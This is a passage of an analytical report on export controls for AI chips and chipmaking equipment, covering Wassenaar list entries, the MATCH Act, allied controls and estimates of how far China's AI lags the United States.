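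Two entries on the Wassenaar control list sound as if they cover ordinary AI hardware, but neither appears to. One contains only the words "neural network integrated circuits", with no performance threshold. Read literally, that might include every AI chip. But the entry is much older than today's AI chips, and until August 2022 Nvidia could sell its A100 to China without a license, so neither the company nor BIS can have read it that way. The other entry covers "neural computers", defined as machines that imitate neurons by changing the connections in their hardware. An ordinary AI server doesn't meet that definition, because it runs a neural network as software and its hardware connections stay the same.

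The entry for high-performance computers is based on a measure called adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. For processors like Nvidia's, the formula is:

Adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × (trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

Scientists need long numbers to simulate weather or nuclear explosions, but AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia gave the B300 very little 64-bit hardware so that it could do more short calculations. The result is that the two measures rank its chips in opposite orders:

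| Chip | 64-bit operations per second (trillions) | Adjusted peak performance | Total processing performance (TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 34 | about 31 | 15,824 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 1.25 | about 1.1 | 60,000 |

The B300 scores nearly four times as high as the H100 on the U.S. measure for AI chips, but only about 4% of the H100's score on Wassenaar's measure. A server with eight B300s would score about 9 on the Wassenaar measure, well under the limit for a whole computer, which was already 29 by the late 2010s. A government that relied on the Wassenaar list alone could let such a server go to China without a license.

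The lists restrict AI chips indirectly, by controlling the tools and knowledge for making them. They cover lithography machines that use light with wavelengths below 193 nanometers, which includes every extreme ultraviolet machine, and the software that prepares patterns for those machines. They also cover the knowledge for designing processor cores that can do more than eight 16-bit multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Many AI processors do thousands, so the list can control the knowledge for designing a chip even if it doesn't control the finished chip.

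An older entry deals with the kind of problem TSMC later had with Sophgo. It covers powerful custom chips, such as those with more than 1,500 electrical contacts, if the manufacturer doesn't know what the chip does or what equipment it will go into. But a customer can give a false answer, and the manufacturer will then believe it knows what the chip is for.

Members could add an entry for AI models to the dual-use list, but it would not cover published models, because the list's general notes exempt software and technology already in the public domain.

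### The intrusion software mistake

In the early 2010s, reporters and researchers found that governments were using European spyware against dissidents. The best-known suppliers were Hacking Team, an Italian company, and Gamma, a British and German group that sold FinFisher. The 2013 plenary responded with controls on tools for "intrusion software".

The definition of intrusion software covered code that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also takes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The drafters knew that security companies handle such code every day, so they controlled the systems for creating, delivering and directing it, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

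The word "technology" caused the most trouble. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's internet router. She writes a short program to prove that an attacker could take over the router, then emails the company an explanation of how the program works. The program fits the definition of intrusion software because it defeats the router's protections and makes the router run outside instructions. The explanation is technology for developing such software, and emailing it to Germany is an export, so she could need a license to tell the company about the flaw.

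The usual exemption for published research would not have helped her. Responsible researchers keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it, so the information they most urgently need to share is unpublished.

On May 20, 2015, BIS proposed a rule to implement the controls. It would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada, and BIS would have denied licenses by default for some tools that exploit undisclosed flaws. More than 200 companies, researchers and others sent comments, most of them critical, and BIS agreed to rewrite the proposal. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. The company withdrew because moving the findings out of Japan was legally difficult.

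Because a better U.S. rule could not fix the text that Wassenaar members share, the Obama administration accepted in March 2016 that members would have to renegotiate it. The 2017 plenary exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack, and narrowed the control on software for directing intrusion tools. BIS put the U.S. version into effect in March 2022, with a new license exception for most legitimate security work.

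The members had a good reason to act in 2013, but correcting their mistake took four years because every member had to agree to the change. The United States avoided most of the harm by never implementing the original control. European governments had adopted it by early 2015, so researchers there worked for several years under restrictions that did not apply in the United States.

An entry for dangerous AI models could cause the same problem. If it covered technology for defeating a model's safeguards, a tester in London might need a license to tell a developer in California how the safeguards had failed.

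### Why non-members copy the lists

Taiwan, Singapore and Israel don't belong to the arrangement, but all three base their controls on its lists. Israeli law refers to the Wassenaar dual-use list directly. Taiwan and Singapore follow the European Union's list, which incorporates Wassenaar's. Taiwan has little prospect of joining, because most members don't recognize it as a state.

Taiwan and Singapore probably follow the Wassenaar control lists mainly to keep their access to foreign technology. TSMC can't run its factories without Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and the governments that license those machines want assurance that Taiwan will stop them from being resold to a third country. Using a control list those governments already know is part of that assurance. Singapore has a similar interest as a port and a center of electronics manufacturing.

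The lists also save governments and companies a great deal of work. A 2004 United Nations Security Council resolution requires every country to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction, and Casey notes that non-members use the lists of Wassenaar and similar groups to meet that requirement. Few governments have enough engineers to write more than 1,000 technical entries themselves. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025) cites Wassenaar among its sources and adds a category of national items. Companies can classify a product once and use much the same classification in dozens of countries.

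The arrangement encourages countries outside it to adopt its lists. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, called the lists "a public good" and said the arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. A country that hopes to join also has a reason to adopt the lists early, because members consider this when judging applications.

Non-members that copy the lists have no vote and no right to see the members' confidential reports. Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but has no say in how the lists describe chips.

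### One list and 42 licensing policies

Members agree to control the items on the Wassenaar list, but each government decides whether to license a particular sale. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines were already on the list, so the company needed a Dutch license to send one to China. The Dutch government granted a license in 2018, but let it expire the following year under pressure from the United States, even though the list had not changed. ASML has never delivered one of these machines to China.

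But the list made the decision much easier, because the Dutch government already had the legal power to refuse and could do so quietly, one application at a time. It had no such power over most of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, which were outside the Wassenaar limit, so it had to write a national control before it could restrict them.

A common list gives each member the chance to stop a sale from its own country, along with some information about what the others have refused. This is very useful for products such as lasers and sensors, which companies in dozens of countries make. Without the list, a government might not know that a sensitive export was taking place. The list is much less effective when members disagree about the buyer, because a company in the most permissive country can still make the sale.

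COCOM dealt with that problem by letting any member veto another's exports, and some American critics have missed the veto ever since. It would be unworkable in Wassenaar, where Russia could use it to stop the Netherlands from sending chipmaking machines to Taiwan. COCOM's members could accept a veto because they were allies facing a common adversary, and even they resented how often the United States used it.

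## Controls agreed outside Wassenaar

A proposed Wassenaar control fails if a single member still objects at the December plenary. The objecting government does not have to explain itself in public, and the sponsor can bring the proposal back the following year. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* estimates that adding a new technology can take up to three years.

If one Wassenaar member objects to listing an item, the other 41 can still control it under their own laws, because the Wassenaar lists are a minimum. The United States and its allies have increasingly relied on this option since 2022. Controls that several like-minded states adopt in parallel, without waiting for every Wassenaar member to agree, are called plurilateral controls.

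### What Russia is thought to have blocked

Russia kept its seat and vote in the Wassenaar Arrangement after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, even though dozens of countries, including most other members, imposed export controls on it. No official list exists of the proposals that have failed since then, so the best evidence of what failed is how governments acted afterward.

In 2024, several Wassenaar members adopted the same export limits on quantum computers. These machines store information in quantum bits, or qubits, which are prone to errors, so the limits combine the number of qubits with an error rate. A machine with 34 qubits needs a license if its basic two-qubit operation fails no more than once in 10,000 tries. Larger machines need one even at higher error rates. *New Scientist* reported in July 2024 that governments with identical limits would not explain the science behind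 them. Mostly the same countries also adopted controls on advanced chip technology, such as know-how for gate-all-around transistors, and on machines that print metal parts. The governments are unlikely to have each arrived at 34 qubits independently. Most likely, their experts had agreed on the wording of these controls in Wassenaar but could not get it adopted there.

The evidence that Russia blocked the controls comes mainly from its opponents. CSIS reports that in May 2024 European Union ministers considered a legal framework for adopting Wassenaar controls even if Russia had vetoed them. VDMA, a German association of machinery makers, wanted members to go ahead with the proposals they had discussed regardless of Russian vetoes. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, also blames Russia. None of these accounts shows how Russia voted on a particular entry, but they agree, and Russia has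 an obvious motive. According to CSIS, Russia uses its membership partly to block proposals that could harm its economy or security.

The case that Russia blocked controls is much weaker for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to submit its entry for these chips, 3A090, to Wassenaar. The entry has never appeared on the Wassenaar list, but there is no public evidence that Russia stopped it. If Russia had been the only obstacle, America's allies could have copied the entry into their own laws, as they did with quantum computers, but no comparable wave of national controls followed. Most allies make few advanced AI chips, so they had little to control, and some may have disliked an entry aimed so openly at China.

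### What the members still agree on

Wassenaar members have amended the control lists every year since Russia invaded Ukraine, so Russia has not blocked every change. However, the 2022 and 2023 amendments did not include quantum computers or AI chips.

The 2024 plenary adopted new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for producing the metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The members also clarified an entry for coated wafers used in chipmaking. So Russia accepted a 3D-printing control three months after the United States had adopted others on its own authority. This suggests that Russia objects to particular proposals rather than to every new control.

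The 2025 statement reports updates to entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, along with the removal of some obsolete items, but does not mention AI chips. Unlike the 2024 statement, it announces no new controls, although an update can make an entry stricter.

The chair's statements list only what members accepted, so they show little about disagreements. They do show that the Wassenaar Arrangement still updates its control lists usefully. Governments need this work, which includes deciding which lasers have become ordinary factory equipment, and it has continued with Russia as a member. South Korea holds the chair for 2026, and the 30th-anniversary plenary was scheduled for December.

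### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The first big step outside Wassenaar concerned chipmaking machines. The American controls of October 2022 stopped Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from selling many tools to advanced Chinese plants, but ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan could still sell theirs.

An earlier case was Project 909, which China started in the 1990s to build up its own chip production. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* recounts that Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it sensitive equipment before American officials had finished discussing their own companies' license applications. In 2022, the new U.S. rules immediately affected American companies, and Applied Materials cut its sales forecast for the quarter by about $400 million. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo expected an agreement with allies within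 nine months.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands took less than four months to reach an understanding, which they concluded in Washington in late January 2023 and did not publish. Japan then added 23 types of equipment to its control list, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography, effective July 23. The Japanese rule requires a license for every destination. It does not name China, but it makes licensing easier for 42 friendly countries and regions, and China is not one of them.

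The Dutch rule took effect on September 1, 2023. It covered certain deposition machines and ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. The Netherlands could adopt it because EU law lets member states impose public-security controls on items that are not on the common EU list.

The Dutch and American limits did not match. The Netherlands controlled immersion lithography machines with an alignment error of 1.5 nanometers or less. In October 2023, BIS set its limit at 2.4 nanometers, which covered two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. For the next 11 months, ASML could need an American license to ship a Dutch machine that the Dutch government did not control. The American requirement ended when the Netherlands added the two models to its own list in September 2024. ASML described this as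 a technical change that would harmonize licensing. It also meant that the Dutch government would again decide whether ASML could ship them.

### An exception for governments with matching controls

On September 6, 2024, BIS turned this kind of arrangement into a general system by creating a license exception called Implemented Export Controls. The same rule added know-how for gate-all-around transistors, quantum computers and metal 3D printers to the Commerce Control List. An American company can export one of these newly controlled items without a license if the destination country has an equivalent control on it. BIS keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items.

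A company in Colorado can ship a cooling system for quantum computers to a laboratory in Europe without a license if BIS's table lists the laboratory's country for that entry. If the country has controlled quantum computers but not their cooling systems, the company must apply for a license. The exemption exists because a country with the same control would itself review any attempt to send the equipment on to China.

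CSIS reports that eleven countries, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia, initially qualified for the exception for at least some of the 24 technologies. The exception gives other governments a reason to adopt the same controls, because their companies and laboratories then get American technology with less delay. BIS can also add a country to the exception on its own, whereas no Wassenaar member can add a country to the arrangement without the other members' agreement.

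But BIS alone judges whether another country's control is equivalent, and it can reverse its decision. Unlike Wassenaar, the exception does not require governments to tell each other which sales they have refused. A government may therefore have the same control list as another and not know that the other has just refused the same buyer. The method also depends on BIS knowing which countries have capable suppliers, because a buyer can go to any supplier that BIS overlooks.

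### National lists in Europe

European governments began adopting their own controls months before the American rule. According to CSIS's timeline, France acted in February 2024, the United Kingdom in March, Italy in July and Spain in August. Norway followed in October. The United Kingdom said it wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system". Japan, which expanded its controls again in September, spoke of supplementing the Wassenaar Arrangement.

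National lists create a loophole inside the European Union because goods move freely between its members. A French company might need a license to export a quantum component to China but not to send it to a neighboring member state that doesn't control it, and a buyer there could then export it to China without one. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the European Commission's vice president for trade, cited this loophole to argue for a single list. EU law partly addresses it by letting a member state apply another's list to its own exporters, but each government has to decide to do so. Separate lists also create work for smaller companies, which may have to classify the same product under several sets of rules.

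The European Commission responded by updating the common EU control list, and the changes took effect on November 15, 2025. The update added quantum computers and the electronics and cooling systems they need, several kinds of chipmaking and inspection equipment, metal 3D printers, and some advanced computing chips, such as those that customers can reconfigure after buying them. The Wassenaar plenary had never adopted many of these controls.

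EU law lets the Commission add items to the EU control list if they match commitments member states have accepted in bodies such as Wassenaar. The Commission treated EU governments' support for a control at Wassenaar as a commitment, even if another Wassenaar member had blocked its formal adoption. Such an objection can therefore no longer keep a control off the EU list if EU governments support it. Member states still decide whether to license a particular sale.

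The United Kingdom has left the EU and maintains its own national entries. But the EU's dual-use rules still apply in Northern Ireland, so the 2025 update took effect there automatically, while exporters in Great Britain continued to follow the list for Great Britain.

### Expelling Russia, replacing Wassenaar or working around it

American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" at a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024. The phrase can mean either removing Russia from the arrangement or continuing without it.

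Removing Russia looks impossible because the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and creating one would need Russia's consent. The other members could all leave and form a new arrangement, but some might not join. India and Turkey have kept up relations with Moscow, and CSIS warns that trying to exclude Russia could lead to the loss of several members.

A new regime could include Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which matter far more to the chip industry than many Wassenaar members do. Shortly after the U.S. controls of October 2022, *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* argued for a broader coalition in which governments would notify each other of exports in advance and coordinate inspections of buyers.

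Countries would have difficulty agreeing on the purpose of a new export control body. European governments are reluctant to join one that exists to restrain China, but members of a body with no stated target might end up arguing about the same sales as Wassenaar members. Many countries' laws also refer to the Wassenaar lists, so abandoning them would leave gaps in controls on products unrelated to chips. A small group of chipmaking countries could avoid those gaps by adding to Wassenaar without replacing it.

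Informal coordination has worked best so far. It produced controls on chipmaking machines within a year of the U.S. rule and on quantum computers while Wassenaar was deadlocked, and it left the older lists in place. Its drawbacks are that the wording differs from country to country and governments don't have to report license refusals. But it is the fastest way for a government to get a control that also covers foreign competitors.

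Agreeing on controls outside Wassenaar requires people who can negotiate the details, and a coalition without a secretariat depends heavily on them. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments and lost experts who negotiated earlier agreements. It is odd for the United States to let such people go while asking its allies to do more.

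### How the MATCH Act would work

Some members of Congress think persuasion has been too slow. On April 2, 2026, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The bill would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and, if they missed it, require the United States to apply its own rules to their companies.

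The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the bill as Baumgartner introduced it, sets out the following steps:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce and State identify the "chokepoint" machines that China and other countries of concern can't produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. They also list the Chinese plants to restrict.
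2. American diplomats ask allied governments to refuse licenses for these machines throughout China, and for anything subject to U.S. rules going to the listed plants.
3. After 150 days, the agencies either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has complied or name those that have not.
4. If any have not, the agencies extend American controls to machines exported from those countries.

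To make the last step work, the bill extends American jurisdiction about as far as it can go. It would cover a foreign machine that contains any controlled American content, or a chip presumably made with American technology. The agencies could also restrict parts. ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines use light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, so the agencies could stop ASML from using them in machines bound for China.

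The limits on servicing may matter as much as those on sales, because Chinese plants already have many foreign machines, which need spare parts, adjustment and software updates to keep working. The bill defines servicing to include installation, repair, training, remote troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance. A Dutch engineer who helped a listed Chinese plant over a video call would need a license, which the agencies would refuse under the bill's original text.

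Baumgartner softened the bill later that month (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

| | Bill introduced on April 2 | Substitute offered at the April 22 committee session |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify machines and plants | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
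| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days |
| Applications to sell the machines | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed plants | License required, with a policy of denial | License required |
| Machines covered at a minimum | Names several types, including all immersion lithography machines | Relies mainly on existing U.S. control list entries |

Both versions exempt plants in China that foreign companies already own, which protects the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Both would expire after five years. If an ally adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its controls for that country, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own.

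### A place in the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a version in the Senate that month. By July, lawmakers were trying to attach it to the annual defense bill along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, a move Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to pass than one that needs its own vote.

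Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach the three measures, according to Faisal. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on December 8 that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had since said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the following year. The House text released later that day included the act.

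Former White House official Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. But *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) reports that the House and Senate had failed to agree on a compromise and introduced different defense bills. They would have to settle on one text before the MATCH Act could become law.

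### The sponsors' case and Europe's reply

The sponsors of the MATCH Act argue that China should not be able to buy from an ally what it can't buy from the United States. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Sen. Pete Ricketts, 2026) says the bill would keep adversaries from buying chokepoint machines "that they cannot build themselves" and close loopholes in servicing. American equipment makers have a commercial interest in the bill because they lose sales to Dutch and Japanese competitors that can keep selling in China.

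Few European officials dispute that some common rules are necessary, but they object to the United States writing them. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten and Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma promised to do everything in their power to have the US proposal dropped, and Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington for the second week of December.

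The Netherlands also has a lot of money at stake. China provided 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025, *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, which would be most of ASML's annual sales in China. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. ASML has a financial interest in making that argument, but American critics of the controls make it too.

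Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Germany has its own interest because Zeiss and Trumpf, two of ASML's main suppliers, are German. After the meeting, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that Europe's controls were effective and had no leakage.

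Šefčovič's remark about leakage doesn't really answer the sponsors. They object mainly to lawful repairs and to lawful sales to China of machines that fall outside the European limits, and even perfect enforcement would allow both.

### Whether pressure brings allies into line

American pressure has worked on the Netherlands before, over ASML's extreme ultraviolet license in 2019 and its deep-ultraviolet machines in 2023 and 2024. Each time, the United States had asked for more than the Dutch government wanted to give. The American threat to regulate ASML directly probably helped, since adopting a Dutch control was the surest way for the Dutch government to keep making the decision itself.

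*New Momentum, Old Problems* doubts that the same approach would work now, partly because it says the Dutch and Japanese governments can't legally apply unilateral controls to items outside the Wassenaar lists. That is too strong, because both did so in 2023. But its point about time is a good one. After the understanding of January 27, 2023, Japan took 177 days to bring its rule into force and the Netherlands took 217. Although both had already agreed in principle, they would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one, which is a reason to prefer the substitute's timetable.

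Political conditions are also worse than in 2023. The earlier agreements were made quietly, so Dutch and Japanese ministers could present their rules as national decisions and give China less reason to retaliate. A public deadline in an American law makes that much harder. The United States has also imposed tariffs on European goods, threatened the territory of a NATO ally and begun licensing H200 chips for China.

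Allies may still comply even if they are angry. ASML can't quickly replace its American light sources, and the Dutch government would probably rather write its own restrictions than have BIS regulate the country's most valuable company. If the MATCH Act passes, the Netherlands and Japan will most likely adopt much of what it requires, late and with some exceptions. The United States would then find it harder to get their agreement to its next request, and European companies would have one more reason to replace American suppliers.

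A reluctant government could also comply on paper by adopting the required list, then license repairs generously. Under the April substitute, such lax licensing would count as a weakening of controls. To detect it, though, American officials would need to know which repairs the Dutch had approved, and they would have to get most of that information from the Dutch government.

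## Whether the controls slow a rival's AI and chip industry

The case for the controls depends on five premises:

1. Computing power limits how good a country's AI can be and how much of it the country can use.
2. The United States and its allies control the supply of that computing power.
3. China cannot soon replace the supply with its own.
4. Diversion is too small to matter.
5. Less computing means less military capability.

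If the first four are true, the controls slow Chinese AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also needs the fifth to be true, because it defends the controls as a security measure. All five are matters of degree. A chip shortage that set Chinese developers back three years would matter far more to Washington than one that set them back three months.

The shortage has several causes. Limits on chip sales leave Chinese companies with fewer good processors. Limits on chipmaking machines lower Chinese factories' yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) leave some finished processors without the memory they need. These limits make computing more expensive in China, and a developer that uses most of its computing for training has less left to serve customers.

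### How much computing each country has

Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

Nobody has published an exact count for either country. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Dan Wang put it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026.

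Individual sites are easier to check because they are visible from space. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much heat the rooftop cooling equipment could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI hardware, with a combined capacity of up to 286 megawatts. Three appeared to be running, and one image showed fans spinning on the cooling towers.

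To work out which chips each building held, Cottier and Bye used estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C processors and 8,000 of the older 910B, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents in total. That is 7% of the computing at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the top figure would be about 12% of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

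A country can have a lot of computing power without any giant sites, so this comparison doesn't measure the national gap. It matters mainly for the largest training runs, which need many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

### From a computing gap to a time gap

Suppose that AI capability depended only on a country's total computing. China would then reach today's American level once its stock of chips had grown to today's American size. The delay depends on the ratio between the two stocks and on how fast China's stock grows:

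Lag in years = log(computing ratio) ÷ log(annual growth)

The world's stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If China's stock grows at that rate, Parrack's ratio gives:

log(9) ÷ log(3.3) ≈ 1.8 years

With Wang's ratio of seven, the gap would take 1.6 years to cover, but the result is sensitive to how fast China's stock grows. If the stock only doubled each year, a ninefold gap would take 3.2 years to cover.

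Chinese models are much closer than that. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading model whose weights anyone can download with the first closed model on public sale to reach the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out.

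Other estimates of the lag are longer. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading closed models when it released a preview in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. Wang estimates that American labs lead by six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months.

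There isn't much sign that the gap has widened as the controls have tightened. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in 2026. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can handle is doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025 but remain far behind in total computing. Chinese models still trailed that year, but the prediction about computing has held up well.

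### Why the model gap is shorter

Comparing individual companies' computing is more useful than comparing national totals, because companies develop the models and American computing is spread across several large developers and many other users. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing of its Chinese counterpart. At the same growth rate, that ratio corresponds to a lag of about one year.

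Better methods shorten it further. Researchers have estimated that improvements in training cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Many of these improvements spread quickly through papers, open models and people changing jobs. If Chinese developers adopted them immediately, the useful computing of a Chinese lab would grow 3.3 × 3, or 9.9-fold, a year:

log(3.5) ÷ log(9.9) ≈ 0.55 years, or about six and a half months

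That is within the range of the published estimates. The inputs are rough, and some methods stay secret for a while, but the calculation shows that a short lag doesn't prove computing is unimportant. A follower can be badly short of chips and still be only months behind, because the computing needed to match last year's best model falls so fast.

Chinese developers have also designed their models to need less computing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that K3's main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming 35 trillion tokens of text. That is less than the Llama-sized run in the first section's example.

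Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that U.S. federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, though analysts also credit the companies' own efficiency for the small gap. If distillation explains much of the small gap, the gap could widen when American companies get better at detecting it.

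Finally, public scores may understate the American lead. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Whether computing is what holds developers back

An American model fits the first premise least well. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, 84 days further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, and export controls did not restrict its purchases. Having plenty of chips evidently isn't enough to keep up, and a skilled team can do a lot with fewer.

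Chinese developers say that a shortage of computing power hurts their work. In its technical report on V3.2, in late 2025, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less computing power for training. Justin Lin, then a technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research. The same month, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders as tempering expectations that their country would soon pull ahead.

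Parrack's estimates suggest that the shortage of computing limits how much AI a country can use more than it limits how good its best model is. A lab with 3.5 times the computing might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so a lab would need about four times the computing to double its speed. But a country with nine times the chips can run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model.

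### Who controls the supply

Huawei's products were good evidence for the second premise until recently, because China's national champion in AI chips relied on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Its leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained the TSMC dies described earlier and, according to a teardown cited by the research group Epoch AI, memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Controlling a supply slows a rival only if the controlling countries withhold it. The U.S. controls arrived in stages, which gave Chinese companies time to stock up. Epoch AI estimates that they bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. It expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, so the memory control may have taken about two years to have its full effect.

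American policy has also loosened. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Deliveries have been far smaller. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had received 20,000 chips, less than 1% of that number.

The controls do less to limit the use of Chinese models abroad. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi or DeepSeek, so a cloud company in Europe or Malaysia can run them on Nvidia chips for its own customers. The November 2026 rule restricts computing for Chinese-headquartered companies, but it doesn't generally stop other companies from running Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps these models spread. A chip shortage in China therefore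 limits how many users DeepSeek can serve itself, but companies elsewhere can still offer its models to more people.

### What China can make

Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei show how far the third premise holds. Some are forecasts for the rest of 2026, and Huawei's price per chip is an assumption.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
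| Computing power of the 2026 chips (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit operations per second, leading chip of 2026 (trillions) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Trillions of 4-bit operations per second for each dollar | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but its share of the computing power is under 4%, and Epoch AI puts it at no more than 6% even at the extremes of its ranges. Comparing annual output with annual output requires a different growth rate from the one for total stocks. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, Huawei's output is about 3.6 years behind Nvidia's:

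log(26) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 3.6 years

Chinese companies other than Huawei also supply AI chips. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 AI processors in 2025, and Cunningham lists several smaller suppliers. But their chips run different software, so a developer can't easily combine them with Huawei's for one large training run.

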